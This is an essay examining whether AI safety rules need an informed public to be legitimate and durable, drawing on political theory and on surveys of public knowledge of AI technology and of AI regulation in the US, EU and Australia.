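# Does AI safety governance need an informed public to be legitimate and durable?

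## What legitimate, durable and informed mean

AI safety policy consists of the laws, rules and official bodies meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In September 2026, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Far fewer know of any existing rules. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the US summary of a 47-country survey, 11% were aware of AI regulations and policies in their country. The survey ended in January 2025, before California passed its law on the most advanced models, so awareness may have risen since.

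A law that hardly anyone has heard of may still deserve obedience, work well and last for decades. But lobbyists may also be able to get it rewritten easily because nobody is watching. Evidence can settle part of the question of whether AI safety governance needs an informed public. The answer also depends on what "legitimate", "durable" and "informed" mean, and people who disagree about it often use the three words differently.

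In late 2026, AI rules differ widely between jurisdictions. The European Union has the AI Act, a single legal framework with stricter duties for riskier uses and for the most capable general-purpose models. The United States has no comparable federal law. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) describes Biden's order as part of an earlier race among governments to set standards. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) singles out among the state's policy innovations, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE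 Act has a similar aim and, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website for businesses, takes effect in January 2027. A few governments also run institutes that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The main open questions in Washington are whether government review of the most capable models before release should be voluntary or required, and whether states may keep making their own rules. AIPI, an advocacy group that polls on AI, asked voters both questions for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

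### Legitimacy

Philosophers and social scientists use "legitimate" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls normative and descriptive. A rule or ruler has normative legitimacy if it has a right to obedience. Whether it has that right is a moral question. It has descriptive, or perceived, legitimacy if the people under it believe it has that right. Researchers study this belief through surveys and by observing behavior. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of political order on the belief alone and set the moral question aside.

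A rule can have normative legitimacy without perceived legitimacy, or the reverse. Suppose that a legislature requires companies to test advanced models before release. Elected members debated the bill in open hearings, courts can review it, and the tests catch real dangers. On most moral accounts, the rule has a right to obedience. But voters may believe that AI companies wrote it for their own benefit, so it lacks perceived legitimacy. Such suspicion is common. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of US adults thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry mainly served the companies, and 9% thought that they mainly protected the public. Suppose instead that the companies did write the law, any of them can pass the tests, and the main effect is to keep small competitors out, but the bill has "safety" in its title and the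 public likes it. That rule has perceived legitimacy but a poor claim to normative legitimacy. Political scientists call this problem capture, meaning that a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it ought to control.

Legitimacy is also a lower standard than being right. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. Similarly, a person may think an AI testing rule is foolish but accept that the legislature had the right to pass it.

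Whether normative legitimacy requires public knowledge depends on the theory. John Locke grounded political authority in consent, and it is hard to see how people could consent to something they don't know about (although Locke had in mind express or tacit consent to a government, not to each of its laws). Joseph Raz's "service conception" doesn't require public knowledge. It holds that an authority is legitimate when its subjects act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a developer already has good reason not to release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer, under commercial pressure, would act on that reason more reliably by following a competent regulator's rules, the regulator has legitimate authority over the developer, whatever the public knows. David Beetham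 takes a position between these. Beetham argues that a power relationship is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. On that view, it seems a rule could be legitimate for people who have never heard of it, provided that someone could defend it to them on grounds they already accept.

People cannot perceive a law as legitimate or illegitimate if they don't know it exists. But they can have a view of the institution that made it, and they may extend that view to whatever the institution does. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. This is a judgement of the government's competence, not its legitimacy, because someone can doubt that Congress will regulate AI well and still accept that doing so is Congress's job.

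Most writers on what makes a rule legitimate now use terms from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy is the "by" part. Binding decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind, who then obey because the laws are in some sense their own. Output legitimacy is the "for" part. Decisions should serve the common interest, and people have reason to obey because government can solve problems that they cannot solve alone, through the market or by voluntary cooperation. AI safety looks like such a problem, since a company that spends six months on testing may lose the market to one that does not. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf argued that European integration was weakening national governments' capacity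 to solve problems and hence their democratic legitimacy, which follows only if legitimacy depends in part on results.

Output legitimacy, for Scharpf, includes limits on what governments may do, such as individual rights, independent courts and the accountability of office holders, so a rule that produced safety by violating a minority's rights would lack output legitimacy. On the input side, Scharpf thought that few modern theorists base legitimacy on the will of the majority alone, and that many want the public's preferences to come out of serious debate. A majority like the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll is plainly an input of some sort, but most of the people in it could not describe a particular law. Much of the disagreement is about whether their view still counts as an authentic preference for one.

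In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt argued that the process of making and running the rules, which lies between what citizens put in and what policy delivers, is a separate source of legitimacy. She called it throughput and judged it by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. For a testing standard, the relevant questions would be whether outsiders can find out who met the officials drafting it, whether independent researchers were heard as well as company lawyers, and who is accountable if the regulator ignores a failed test.

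Schmidt also claims that throughput works differently from the other two. Good results can partly make up for thin participation, and wide participation can partly make up for middling results. A good process cannot make up for either, but an incompetent, corrupt, biased or oppressive one discredits the whole arrangement, however effective the policy or extensive the participation. Schmidt was writing theory about the European Union and did not measure this, so applying it to AI rules is conjecture, though plausible. If it does apply, informing the public will not always strengthen AI safety policy. People who know little about how officials wrote a rule will not notice if the process was bad, so ignorance may protect the rule's reputation until a scandal breaks. In that case, better information would lower the rule's perceived legitimacy, perhaps deservedly.

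### Durability

A policy is durable to the extent that it keeps its substance over time. The most obvious way to lose that substance is repeal, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI. Lawmakers can also weaken a rule, for instance by replacing a duty to have outsiders test a model with a duty to describe the company's own tests. They can postpone it until the systems it was written for are obsolete. A rule can also remain law while the agency responsible has no staff to enforce it. This last failure is the hardest to see from outside, and it doesn't show up in a count of laws still in force.

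Preemption, in which a national law overrides state or local laws on the same subject, also threatens American state laws. The Senate rejected such a provision 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025, but within months House leaders were considering attaching one to a defence bill, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*. In June 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, attacked a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Supporters of preemption generally reply that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. Whether the substance of the state laws lasts depends on whether the federal law keeps the duties they impose, because preemption without those duties amounts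 to repeal by Congress.

A durable rule can also change. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could become less effective, even with its text unchanged, if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less. Preserving the substance of the rule would then mean amending its text.

Policies can last without being legitimate. The captured law described above might survive for decades, because the companies that gain from it would lobby to keep it and nobody else would care enough to object. A safety rule that no election could change would be extremely durable, but it would have a serious problem of input legitimacy. Legitimate policies can also be short-lived. One elected president issued Biden's order and another withdrew it less than fifteen months later. Someone who regrets the withdrawal can still accept that both presidents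 had the right to act.

There is still reason to expect legitimacy and durability to go together. Weber thought that belief in an order's legitimacy makes people's behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit does. Scharpf later connected legitimacy with whether people refrain from noncompliance, civil disobedience and violent protest. Both had in mind ordinary people who must obey the rules. AI safety rules are unusual because they mainly bind a small number of companies, whose lawyers know the text very well, while members of the public have nothing to comply with. If public belief makes these rules last, it probably does so through votes, protest and politicians' fear of both, which requires people to notice when someone tries to undo a rule.

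### Being informed

"Informed" covers at least four things, and surveys often measure one while the commentary discusses another.

Awareness is having heard of something. Caltech (2026) measured awareness alone by asking registered voters which companies they had heard of from a list of ten technology and AI companies. A respondent can recognize a company's name without knowing what it makes. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a looser measure and found that about three quarters of US adults had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI.

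Factual knowledge is what a person gets right on a test about the technology. One question might be whether a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. (It generally composes them word by word from patterns learned in training, though many chatbots can also search the web.) Many people who use a chatbot daily could get that question wrong.

Policy knowledge means knowing which rules exist or are under discussion, and who is responsible for them. The figure people usually cite comes from the global report of the survey mentioned at the start, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Across 47 countries, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Even this is a generous measure, because it relies on self-reports. Someone with a vague sense that "there is some EU thing" can count as aware, and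 a question that asked respondents to name a law and say what it requires would very likely produce a lower score.

Self-assessed knowledge is how much people think they know. In the Verasight poll, a third of respondents said they were unsure or lacked the information to judge the industry's proposals, while 89% of the same sample supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. These answers can be consistent, because a person can be confident about the goal and unsure about a particular bill. People who understand the subject fairly well also sometimes answer "I don't have enough information."

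These kinds of knowledge are only loosely related. University of Melbourne and KPMG found correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 between awareness of AI regulation and having training in AI or greater AI literacy. Squared, those figures mean the measures share roughly 12% to 18% of their variation. The report suggests literacy programmes as one way to raise awareness of the rules. That may be right, but with correlations of that size, many people could still understand AI and know nothing of the law. Knowing about policy also doesn't by itself give people a say in it. Among the 47 countries, awareness of AI regulation was highest (49%) in China, where citizens cannot vote out the government that makes the rules.

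Anyone who argues that the public must be informed needs to specify which kind of knowledge and what effect it would have. Policy knowledge seems most likely to help a law survive an attempt at repeal, since people have to know that they have something to lose. Understanding what the technology can do and what regulation would cost may matter more for input legitimacy than knowing the names of statutes.

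### Three answers

Some hold that AI safety rules need an informed public, because people cannot authorise rules they do not understand and will not defend rules they have never heard of. Others think accountable experts are enough. On this view, rules have all the authority they need and a fair chance of lasting if competent people write them, elected politicians and courts can overrule those experts, and the rules prevent harm. A third group thinks a small number of citizens, chosen by lottery and given time to study and debate the issue, can stand in for the wider public and supply the informed judgement it has no time to form.

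## What the public knows about AI and its regulation

All three answers assume that most people know little about AI and less about the rules for it. Surveys show that in most rich countries, no more than about one person in six knows of any law or policy on AI. People know more about the technology itself. Nearly everyone has heard of AI and most people know that it makes mistakes, but few know how it works.

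### Awareness

Americans' awareness of AI is high and seems to have stopped rising. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of adults had heard at least a moderate amount about it in spring 2026, and 76% had in June and July (1,320 respondents). *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) updates a longer series from the polling organization Pew. The share who had heard "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, then only to 48% in February 2026, when almost all the rest had heard a little. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the last two figures are not perfectly comparable.

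Awareness also varies between countries. Pew Research Center found that 53% of adults in Japan had heard or read a lot about AI, but only 12% in Kenya. The figure was 52% in France and 30% in Spain, although both are subject to the EU AI Act.

What people have heard about is less clear. When Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3% mentioned search engines. About half of American adults do not use chatbots at all. So two people who tell a pollster they want AI regulated may be thinking of different things, and neither may have in mind the few highly capable models that laws like California's cover.

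### How the technology works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research gave 2,301 American adults a short multiple-choice test about chatbots. They published the full dataset, which the education professor Punya Mishra analyzed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Mishra reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Only 39% knew that the systems learned to write from huge amounts of existing text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules for them.

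People did worst on the question of what a chatbot does when asked something. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Another 45% chose the same wrong answer, that the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, which indicates that people were not guessing at random. Some of them may have been thinking of chatbots that search the web. Of the rest, 21% thought that it follows a script, and 6% that a person in the background writes each reply.

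Regular chatbot users did no better on that question, with 27% answering correctly. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", or make things up (49% against 52%). People seem to learn what a chatbot is good for by using it, but not how it produces its answers.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of public knowledge. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and asked whether they agreed with true and false statements about AI's mistakes.

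| Statement | Answered correctly | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might be wrong (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question (true) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| An AI connected to the internet will never make things up (false) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth (false) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
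| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 49% | 36% | 15% |

The two surveys are compatible, because a person can know that a chatbot is sometimes wrong without knowing why. The statements were also easier than the multiple-choice test, because people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and agreeing with the first two was correct. Fewer people were right about the last two, each of which describes a plausible way to keep AI truthful.

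Knowing that AI makes mistakes is probably enough for someone to want companies to test it, but judging whether a particular testing rule would work takes more knowledge. Developers train a model on data and then have to test it to find out what it can do, which is the main reason for having testing rules. Someone who thinks that programmers wrote down a chatbot's rules could reasonably conclude that a company only has to read those rules to know what the chatbot will do. Of the people Eom and colleagues surveyed, 42% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and only a third disagreed. People who believe that will find it hard to see the point of a rule against losing control of AI.

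Both surveys date from the second half of 2025. Chatbots and the news about them have changed a lot since then, so people may understand chatbots better now.

### The rules

Few people know about AI rules, even where the rules are extensive. The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in the world, entered into force in August 2024, a few months before the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries. Yet in most advanced economies, including most of the EU countries surveyed, fewer than 17% of respondents were aware of any AI law, regulation or policy. The Czech Republic had the lowest figure of all, at 5%, and Norway, which is not in the EU, had the highest of any advanced economy, at 32%. The Act evidently had not made Europeans more aware of AI law, at least in its first months, when few of its duties applied. KPMG sells AI advice to businesses, so it has an interest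 in showing that people need more information about AI, but that is hardly enough to explain figures this low.

Awareness is a little higher when a pollster names the law. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports on a survey of 1,001 people by the polling firm Forsa, in which at most 28% had heard of the law. The TÜV Association commissioned the survey, and its members inspect and certify products and would gain business from strict rules.

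The most detailed evidence comes from Australia. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (Safe AI Campaign, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults by the pollster Talbot Mills Research. Only 4% said they had seen or heard anything in the past few months about the government announcing plans or actions on AI. When the next question named the Australian AI Safety Institute and the National AI Plan, 9% said they had heard about announcements on either.

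The first of those two figures is lower than the second, but it should be at least as high, because anyone who had recently heard about the Institute or the Plan had heard about a government plan on AI. The names probably jogged some people's memories, but others may have said yes only because the names sounded familiar. When the pollster asked the 86 people who had said yes to the first question what they remembered, 37% were unsure and only 8% mentioned a national AI plan or strategy, which is about seven people out of 2,010. Real knowledge of the policy was therefore well below 9%. It was also concentrated among the young, since 17% of people under 30 said they had heard of the Institute or the Plan, compared with 2% of those aged 60 and over.

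The pollster then described the Institute in a sentence, and 57% of respondents expected it to be effective, though most had not heard of it before the poll. The description was favourable, like one a government press office would write. It said the Institute was "intended to strengthen Australia's ability to keep people safe from AI". The Safe AI Campaign itself argues for clear, enforceable rules. The result is some evidence that Australians are willing to give such a body a chance, but not that their support would survive a critical news story.

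The same caution applies to polls on American state laws, which mostly measure support rather than awareness. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, reported that 84% of New York voters supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it while the bill was still before the legislature. It's unlikely that 92% of voters already had a view on it, so most were presumably reacting to the pollster's description. Descriptions of a bill can differ greatly. The *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), for example, described SB 1047, a California safety bill, as one that would "create a new California state regulatory agency".

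Many people judge AI regulation without knowing what the rules are. In the 47-country survey, 43% thought that existing laws and safeguards were enough to make AI use safe, but only 17% knew of any, so at least 26% were satisfied with the rules without knowing of any. In the Forsa survey, 68% of Germans had little or no confidence that government policy in Germany and Europe would limit the harms of AI, and 72% had never heard of the AI Act, so at least 40% distrusted the policy without having heard of its main law. If these people were judging government in general, improving the law would do little to change their minds unless they heard about it.

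### Goals and means

People who know little about AI rules can still firmly want them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% called it very important. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from the same month by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten adults said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that most respondents to a YouGov survey in seven EU countries put effective regulation of AI ahead of encouraging its development.

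Americans agree much less on what to do and who should do it. Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job.

The contrast is sharpest in Annenberg's spring survey. Only 1% of respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. But 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Some of this difference may come from the question format. Annenberg's "not sure" category combines people who did not know with people who refused to answer, and if only one of the questions offered an explicit "not sure"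 option, that would have inflated its figure. Still, 42% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, compared with 28% of heavy users, which is the pattern we would expect if the uncertainty were real.

Answers about who should lead on AI regulation also depend on the options offered. In Annenberg's survey, 52% chose the federal government and only 15% the states. But GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that a majority of Massachusetts voters wanted their state to lead on AI safety standards instead of waiting for other states or the federal government. People in Massachusetts may well differ from the rest of the country, but the wording of the alternative also matters, because few people will choose "waiting" on an issue that worries them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) included a compromise option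 in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. In that poll, 50% wanted to let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating it. These results are compatible, since many people probably want a national law and would like their state to act in the meantime. But they give members of Congress very little guidance on whether a weak national law should override a strong state one.

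AIPI's best-known result has a similar gap. In the same poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", but the question did not specify what that would be, as AIPI acknowledges. Researchers use the idea to cover quite different measures. A government could control access to the specialized chips that advanced AI needs, a company could cut off customers' access to a model or restrict what it can do, or someone could disconnect the power or the network at a data center. The first would impose costs on chipmakers and their customers all the time, while the last would cost nothing until someone used it. Respondents who agreed that there should be an off switch were not choosing among these measures.

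AIPI favors regulation, and it recruited its respondents from opt-in web panels, which are generally less reliable than the random samples that Pew and AP-NORC use. But Quinnipiac, which has no obvious stake, found equally strong support for independent safety standards, so the general wish for rules is not a product of advocates' polling. AIPI also asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found majorities from 59% to 78%, so the form of the question changed the size of the majority a good deal but not the direction of opinion.

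### How settled these opinions are

Public support that changes from month to month would give a law little protection, and most polls make it difficult to tell whether opinion on AI is that changeable. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research up to January 2025 in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They concluded that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that the field lacked good studies tracking opinion over time. Annenberg's two surveys help fill that gap, because 1,241 people took part in both, about four months apart.

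Annenberg calculated the correlation between people's answers in the spring and summer waves. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the spring answers did not help predict the summer ones. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the United States, 0.55 for attitudes to new data centers nearby, 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, and 0.66 for how often they used it. Annenberg did not report a correlation for whether people thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which is the opinion that matters most here.

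The correlation of 0.55 measures how closely people kept their positions relative to one another, not the percentage who kept their opinion. It also does not show whether opinion as a whole moved. If everybody had become more hostile to data centers by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1. The national average can also stay the same while many people change their answers. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, although many individuals gave a different answer the second time.

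Some of those people had not changed their minds. Survey answers contain measurement error, since people misread questions, click the wrong box, or hesitate between "somewhat" and "strongly" and choose differently on different days. Error of this kind lowers the correlation even if everyone's real opinion stays fixed. In the simplest model, where the errors are random and the question is equally reliable in both waves,

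observed correlation = correlation between real opinions × reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Annenberg did not estimate reliability. If it were 0.7, the correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 would imply correlations of about 0.79 and 0.91 between people's real opinions, which would be fairly stable. If it were 0.9, the implied figures would be only 0.61 and 0.71. Two waves of data cannot show which is closer to the truth. A third would help, because random error does not accumulate over time and real change usually does.

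The question about how much people had heard about AI gives a rough idea of how noisy the answers are. People can't unhear what they have heard, and the overall figures hardly moved between the waves, so there was probably little real change. But the correlation was still only 0.56. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must be noise, for example because people were inconsistent about what counts as "a moderate amount", so noise could also account for a good part of the shortfall in the other correlations. It seems that most people have a real leaning on AI, but that the exact answer they give on a particular day is unreliable.

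Opposition to building data centers in the respondent's own area did grow, however, from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition grew from 31% to 44%. The rise was about as large among people who took part in both waves, so it did not come from a change in who answered. Over the same four months, the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI, a less local and concrete issue, went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance.

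Even on data centers, people's answers can depend as much on the options offered as on when they are asked. When AIPI asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safety standards and other protections, including retraining for workers, support for the same ban fell to 38%. This 19-point difference within a single survey is larger than the rise Annenberg measured over four months. A person can sensibly prefer a ban to no rules and good rules to a ban, so the difference does not show that voters are fickle. But it does mean that politicians who control which options are considered have considerable influence over what the public appears to want.

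Party loyalty could also change these opinions later. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 24% of Americans said Kamala Harris would have done "about the same" as Donald Trump on AI regulation, a larger share than in any of the other seven policy areas surveyed. The gap between the parties was also the smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points. If one party came to oppose AI regulation openly and often, some of its voters would probably follow.

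### Inattention and secrecy

People lack knowledge about AI policy for different reasons, and more education would help with only some of them. Australians could have found out in a minute whether their country had an AI Safety Institute, but most had no particular reason to look. When the Safe AI Campaign's pollster asked about the importance of ten issues, nearly all of them related to technology, AI came eighth, with 68% of respondents considering it important, compared with 87% for digital privacy. According to KPMG, Australians were also the least interested of the 47 nations in learning more about AI, with 49% reporting moderate or high interest. This inattention can end quickly if a scandal or an accident gives people a reason to look.

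The chatbot users who thought that their chatbot was consulting a database misunderstood the technology despite using it regularly. Teaching could help them, but more news coverage of AI probably would not.

Teaching and attention don't help the public understand AI when a company has not disclosed the facts. AIPI notes that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defense. People could at least know that Mythos existed and roughly why Anthropic was holding it back. They may know much less about models that a company uses only internally. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely.

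People form their views of AI mainly from the products they can use and the news they see. If companies keep their most dangerous systems internal, even someone who has read every public document on AI safety could be badly wrong about the current risk. Polls would then measure people's reactions to the models that companies had chosen to show them. There can be good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how Mythos attacks software would help criminals. But it means that part of the public's ignorance results from decisions by a few companies, and only those companies, their employees or a government with the power to demand information can reduce it. One way to do so is to legally protect employees who report safety problems, which 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported in AIPI's poll. A law can also require companies to report to a regulator in confidence, but this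 would inform officials about the risks without informing the public.

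## The view that AI safety rules need an informed public

Some people think AI safety rules need an informed public, not just informed officials. They argue that legitimacy requires this because AI companies impose risks on everyone, and people have a right to reasons they can judge for themselves. They argue that durability also requires it because companies will get the rules weakened if nobody is watching. The two arguments require different amounts of public knowledge, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

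### Dewey's public

The classic starting point for the legitimacy argument is the philosopher John Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey called a transaction private if it affects only the people who take part in it. If it seriously affects others, he argued, those others form a public, which needs officials to look after its interests. One of his examples was the blood feud. A feud began between two people but drew in whole families and could last for generations, until the people harmed by feuds set up ways of making peace.

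Selling access to an AI model is private in this sense as long as it affects only the developer and the customer. If the customer could use the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients belong to a public, even if they have never heard of the developer.

In "Search for the Great Community", a chapter of *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey argued that a scattered public cannot define or express its interests until it recognizes itself as a public. Patients who do not know that an AI model endangers them will not ask for protection. Officials may protect them anyway, but Dewey doubted that experts could govern well for long without hearing from the people they served. He wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

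Dewey agreed with the journalist Walter Lippmann that no citizen is competent to judge every public question, and he left investigation to experts. The public only had to be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for its common concerns. He added that nobody could tell how well ordinary people would judge until open inquiry replaced secrecy and propaganda. His point about secrecy poses a problem for AI companies that keep their strongest models internal.

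The shoe comparison works less well for the harms that AI safety rules mainly target. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot can describe the harm from experience. But ordinary experience doesn't help the public estimate how likely a catastrophe is when it hasn't happened yet. People do know better than experts how much risk they are willing to take, and for what.

### Blind deference and imposed risk

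The philosopher Cristina Lafont treats that kind of knowledge as central. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she opposes any arrangement that expects citizens to defer blindly to other people's political decisions, including those of experts and of small groups chosen by lot. Herzog quotes her in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* as saying that citizens must be able to identify with the laws they live under and endorse them as their own.

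In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says that people defer "blindly" only when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would make themselves if they thought about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin defers blindly, and so does a citizen who obeys experts because they are likely to be correct but has no idea whether they share her values. A citizen who knows nothing about the technical subject does not defer blindly if she has some reason to think that the people deciding share her interests, values and aims.

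Suppose a regulator must decide whether to hold back a model that would speed up medical research for six months, to rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would help someone create a dangerous virus. Voters don't need to know how the regulator's scientists estimated that chance. But whether the delay is worth it is not a technical question, and on Lafont's view experts have no right to settle it according to their own preferences. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, makes the same point about the COVID-19 pandemic. Doctors and economists could tell people what choices they faced, but citizens had to decide which economic risks were worth taking to save lives.

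Her reason is that laws coerce people. Those who impose a law therefore owe everyone subject to it, even people who know little or are plainly wrong, reasons those people can reasonably accept. In her view, free consent does not remove this duty. Citizens who handed all decisions to a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could take the power back later.

AI safety rules coerce hardly anyone except developers, so this reasoning doesn't directly give the wider public a claim to be informed. It needs the further premise that a rule letting a company release a model after certain tests also lets it expose everyone else to whatever danger remains. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are now setting the acceptable level of that danger without democratic deliberation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial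 Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry cannot set it alone, partly because infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. It cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. But a third party could be a regulator the public knows nothing about, so this is more an argument against self-regulation than for informing the public.

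With the premise about risk added, the full argument runs as follows:

1. AI safety rules determine how much risk of serious harm companies may impose on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Imposing a large risk on people is legitimate only if there are reasons for it that they could reasonably accept.
3. The people at risk must be able to assess those reasons for themselves.
4. They cannot do so without knowing roughly what the risk is, what the rules require and what stricter rules would cost.
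5. Therefore, AI safety rules are legitimate only if the public knows these things.

The third premise, that people must be able to assess the reasons for themselves, is the one open to dispute. Someone can accept that good reasons must exist and that officials must publish them without accepting that the public must be able to understand them.

Lafont's own account doesn't need a premise this strong. For her, it is enough that people have grounds to think that whoever assesses the reasons shares their priorities. The public would then need to know less about AI and more about who is making the rules and what they are trying to achieve. Many Americans seem to lack such grounds. In the polls described earlier, about four in ten thought that neither party would handle AI well, and a similar share thought that the industry's proposals mainly served the industry. If those proposals became law,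 the people who distrust them would even have reason to expect decisions they disagreed with.

Lafont's standard may be too easy to meet in another respect. She says citizens who are mistaken about whether a decision-maker shares their values are wrong but not blind. So someone who trusts a captured regulator because its press releases are reassuring would probably meet the standard. Anyone who wants the public's trust to be well founded has to ask for more knowledge than Lafont does.

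### Rules that people can recognize

Lafont asks when a law has a right to obedience, while Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks when people will believe it does. He argues that good performance is not enough to earn that belief, and his main example is social media. The platforms gave far more people a way to publish and organize, but the public still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. He thinks a perfectly benevolent AI could likewise face a crisis of legitimacy.

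Abiri proposes three principles for avoiding one. Integration means making the rules in institutions that people already accept as lawmakers. Contestation means people can challenge a decision and have it reviewed impartially. Familiarity, which bears most on public knowledge, means people can recognize, anticipate and navigate how they are governed. It draws on what the scholar of science and law Sheila Jasanoff calls "civic epistemologies", the ways a society publicly tests claims and comes to find them credible. One society may trust an adversarial hearing and another a white paper from an official body, so the same explanation of a rule could persuade people in one country and fail in another.

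Abiri tests familiarity by asking whether ordinary people can find the rules, understand what an AI tool is doing in their world, and predict outcomes well enough to act. He does not ask for everyone to be technically literate. He recommends plain-language rulebooks, stable terms, a public record of changes, and a single place to look them up, with short summaries for most people and full documents for watchdogs.

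Most of this argument concerns power that people experience through AI systems, such as a program that denies a benefits claim. A law on testing advanced models gives the public nothing to navigate, so only part of the argument applies. Integration applies best, and would be a reason to prefer testing standards adopted by a legislature to the same standards in a company's policy. Contestation is harder to apply because a testing rule produces no individual decision to appeal. The nearest equivalent might be a right to petition the regulator to change the rule, with the regulator required to respond.

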